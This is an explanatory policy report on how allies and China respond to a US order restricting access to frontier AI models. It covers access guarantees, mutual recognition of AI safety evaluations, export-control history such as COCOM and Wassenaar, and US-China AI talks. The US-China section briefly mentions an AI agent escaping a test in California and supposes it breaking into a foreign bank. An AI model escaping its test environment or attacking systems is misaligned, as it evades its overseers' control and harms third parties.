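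Britain helped build Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, but lost access to its encrypted government service when it left the EU. The British government set aside £92 million to study a separate system and dropped the idea in 2020. Countries that pool their money for a shared AI model would need to agree beforehand on what happens if one of them leaves.

### Are governments finding other suppliers?

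Plenty of evidence shows that governments want alternatives, but much of it predates the June order. Earlier that month the European Commission proposed a package of measures to strengthen Europe's chips, cloud services, AI and open-source software. Canada published a strategy that promised its citizens a choice of AI tools. Governments take months to write such documents, so neither can be a response to the loss of Fable 5. Bracy also cites a Wired article about dozens of European governments, companies and other organisations that were leaving large American technology companies or planning to.

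Few of the new models would replace Mythos 5. RUSI mentions a planned British "sovereign frontier" model, backed by defence companies such as BAE Systems, and two regional projects, Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia, that mainly serve local languages and needs. The EU spent the summer negotiating for Mythos 5. It reasonably wants both to depend less on American models and to have the best model available, so American developers have not yet lost their most important allied customers over the events of June.

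A rough calculation shows why so few states try to build a frontier model. (The figures are invented.) Suppose a country expects a 20% chance each year of losing its main model for 18 days, at a cost of €10 million a day. Its expected loss is

0.2 × 18 × €10 million = €36 million a year

A national frontier model that cost €1 billion a year would be far too expensive as insurance. Keeping an open-weight model ready on the country's own servers might cost €20 million and prevent €24 million of the loss, or two-thirds of it, so it would be worth doing.

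This average leaves out the worst case. A foreign government is most likely to cut a country off during a serious dispute, when the country may also be under attack and need the model most. A state that fears this should spend more on insurance than the calculation suggests.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend combining several forms of protection, because none is sufficient. The table sets out four of them with their main weaknesses.

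| Protection | What it helps with | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated guarantees of access | Cut-offs without notice | The supplier's government can break its promise |
| Running models on domestic servers | A foreign host closing accounts | Somebody else still has to supply the weights |
| Keeping an open-weight model ready | Losing any hosted model | The best ones are mostly Chinese, and new versions may stop coming |
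| Sharing the cost of a model with neighbours | Relying on a single foreign supplier | The partners may fall behind or disagree about access |

They also recommend spending on ordinary cyber security, since most attackers still get in through basic failings such as unpatched systems. Installing updates, for example, makes a hospital safer whichever model it uses.

### Notice and guaranteed access

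Christakis criticises the US government for not consulting, or at least notifying, its allies in June. When officials send an order to the developer, they could easily tell allied cyber agencies about it, including the reason and the expected duration. Telling them days ahead would increase the risk of a leak to attackers, but even an hour's notice would let a national agency warn hospitals to switch to another model. SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* quotes Fiona Phillips, a technology lawyer, who points out that chip controls generally set out restrictions in advance, so companies can plan for them.

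Allies would gain more from a guarantee that an emergency order won't apply to their main defenders. Officials would keep a list of organisations that could go on using a restricted model unless the danger came from their own use of it. The list would include national cyber agencies and perhaps large hospitals and power companies. The exemption of 26 June worked this way for American organisations, and Lutnick could have added ENISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre the same day. The British centre has since launched Cyber Shield, an initiative meant to use frontier AI for national defence, so another cut-off might do more damage.

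A promise of continued access is hard to make believable. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the June order left allied businesses and governments with no contractual remedy. Better contracts would help only slightly, because a supplier has to obey its own government. In 2025 Microsoft promised its European customers that it would challenge in court any government order to suspend their services, but a lawsuit would probably take longer than the 18 days the June controls lasted. A guarantee from the American president would be stronger, and a guarantee written into statute would be stronger still.

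A written guarantee of access would benefit the United States too. If ENISA finds a flaw in Linux, American companies also get the fix. Rasser argues that unpredictable cut-offs push foreign customers towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as good. A guarantee would give those customers a reason to keep using American models.

### Joint testing and mutual recognition

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They can compare methods and run the same tests on the same model. In July 2025 members published the results of a joint exercise on AI agents, which included hacking tasks. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3.

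The network can't require a developer to hand over a model, and it has no common threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release. Rasser writes that most allied bodies lack the computing power, security-cleared staff and access to models needed to review a frontier model. For now, the network is better at improving tests than at deciding who may use a model.

Rasser proposes that allies build on it by first recognising each other's security evaluations, then adopting common tests and eventually aligning their export controls. He would also invite India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan to join.

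Mutual recognition means that states accept each other's evaluations of a model. Suppose CAISI finds that a new model can't break into a defended network, and Japan recognises CAISI's work. Japanese officials would rely on that finding instead of repeating the test. They would still decide for themselves whether to restrict the model, and could do so because of some other risk or because Japan tolerates less risk than the United States does.

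Governments have recognized each other's evaluations of ordinary security products since the 1990s. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard, about 30 governments accept certificates for products such as firewalls and smart cards that laboratories in other member countries have tested. But they generally accept only the less demanding tests. A government that needs more assurance can insist on its own evaluation, and the agreement lets members make exceptions for national security. Recognition of AI evaluations would probably have similar limits.

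Common Criteria also suggests a different order from Rasser's. The governments first merged their separate standards into one, then signed the worldwide recognition agreement. A country can't easily accept another's result without knowing whether the test was as difficult as its own, so allies may need at least a few common tests before they can recognise each other's results. They could start with a simulated network like the one the British institute used, since several governments already know the results.

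Recognition depends on trust, which can disappear quickly. European aviation regulators normally rely on much of the FAA's work on American aircraft. After two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, the Europeans did their own review of the changes to the aircraft and let it fly again about two months after the FAA did. An AI agreement should therefore let a member repeat a test when it has a specific doubt.

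Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to cooperation. The Commission has to give a developer the exact grounds for restricting its model, so it could hardly rely on an American finding if the test and the pass mark were classified. The United States would have to publish more, or share classified results with allies under strict conditions. Rasser argues that a review system based on a published law, with appeals to a court, would also give allies more reason to trust American decisions.

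### Why export controls are hard to align

Aligned export controls come last in Rasser's plan because allies would have to agree on whom to exclude. The longest attempt at such an agreement was COCOM, the committee that the United States and its allies used from 1950 to decide what technology to keep from the Soviet bloc. By the end it had 17 members, and any of them could block a decision.

Even these close allies quarrelled over export controls. In June 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from using American technology to help build a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany told the companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan lifted the controls in November. The committee also depended on each member to enforce the rules on its own companies. In 1987 it emerged that a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba had sold the Soviet Union machine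 tools that could help make submarine propellers quieter.

COCOM closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later. Its 42 members, which include Russia but not China, agree on lists of weapons and dual-use technology. Each member then decides for itself which licences to grant.

The arrangement's attempt to control hacking software is a useful warning for rules on frontier models. Members added "intrusion software" to the list in 2013. When the US government proposed its version of the rule in 2015, security researchers objected that it would also restrict the tools and information they used to repair systems. Members agreed on exceptions in 2017, and the United States published its final approach in 2021, eight years after the original decision. A frontier model would have gone out of date many times in that period. The researchers' objection was much like the one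 to the June order, which took a tool from defenders to keep it from attackers.

Russia can now block changes to the Wassenaar lists, so some allies have begun to adopt export controls outside them. In 2024 the United States introduced new controls on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment, and dropped the licence requirement for many exports to countries with equivalent controls. This is a promising model for the last stage of Rasser's plan. A small group can act without waiting for all 42 members, and each country that joins gets easier access in return.

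A group of American allies can't control Chinese models. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that separate national rules leave gaps between jurisdictions, which people tend to use to get around the rules. After 4 November, the largest gap for an attacker who wanted Mythos 5 was that they could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, instead.

### Countries outside the alliances

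Most countries belong to none of these groups. They still benefit when others repair widely used software. A patch for Linux protects a hospital in Peru just as well as one in Ohio. But if the Peruvian hospital uses a booking system written by a local company, Anthropic's partners are unlikely to check it.

Open models can fill part of this gap. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that these models are cheaper and easier to adapt to local needs, and that countries afraid of losing American models may turn to Chinese ones. According to RUSI, Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models in Africa and Latin America. These users would depend on Beijing for future versions, but nobody could take back the copies they already had.

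In 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every country. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. It covers only non-military AI and can't order a company or a government to do anything. Chatham House wanted it to spread trusted evidence about AI's risks and to serve as a basis for cooperation among middle powers. Such evidence and cooperation are useful to a country without its own testing institute, but they wouldn't give its cyber agency access to Mythos 5.

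A stronger UN role would need American support, which looks unlikely. At a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### Talks between the United States and China

Trump has been more willing to talk to China directly. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written before the two presidents met in Beijing in May, gives two reasons why access rules might lead Washington to hold such talks. If American developers have to wait for a review and Chinese developers don't, the Chinese will catch up faster. And if only one country restricts its most dangerous models, criminals can use the other country's.

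The US and China had a poor record of cooperating on AI before the Beijing summit. At their only previous government talks on the subject, in Geneva in May 2024, US officials focused on the misuse of AI, while Chinese officials focused on US restrictions. After the summit, China announced a new dialogue, but the US government issued no similar statement at first, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

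Chinese and US officials held a first discussion of AI during trade talks in September (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi visited Washington later that month, and the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent*, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

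If an AI agent escaped from a test in California, as OpenAI's did in July, and broke into a Chinese bank, Chinese officials might take this for an attack by the US government. A quick message through the US-China AI channel could prevent retaliation, and neither side would have to reveal how its models work. But the channel is useful only if somebody answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon. Public statements about the AI channel don't specify who will staff it or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

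On 10 November Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This is the closest their talks have come to access rules. Such an exchange falls well short of mutual recognition, since each country could learn from the other's testing methods and still ignore its test results.

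Going further would be difficult. Geopolitechs describes Chinese fears that joint tests could become a way to spy on Chinese developers, particularly if foreign testers examined the weights and code. But promises that nobody could check would give little assurance. Open-weight models avoid part of this problem, because American testers can download and examine them without anyone's permission, but closed Chinese models and anything else a developer has not released do not. Chinese analysts, like America's allies, also doubt that a later US government would keep its predecessor's promises.

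Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This extends a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement doesn't restrict who may use a civilian model such as Mythos 5 or Kimi K3.1 Pro.

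Rivalry over chips continued throughout. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent also said that America's best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was to stay ahead of them. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
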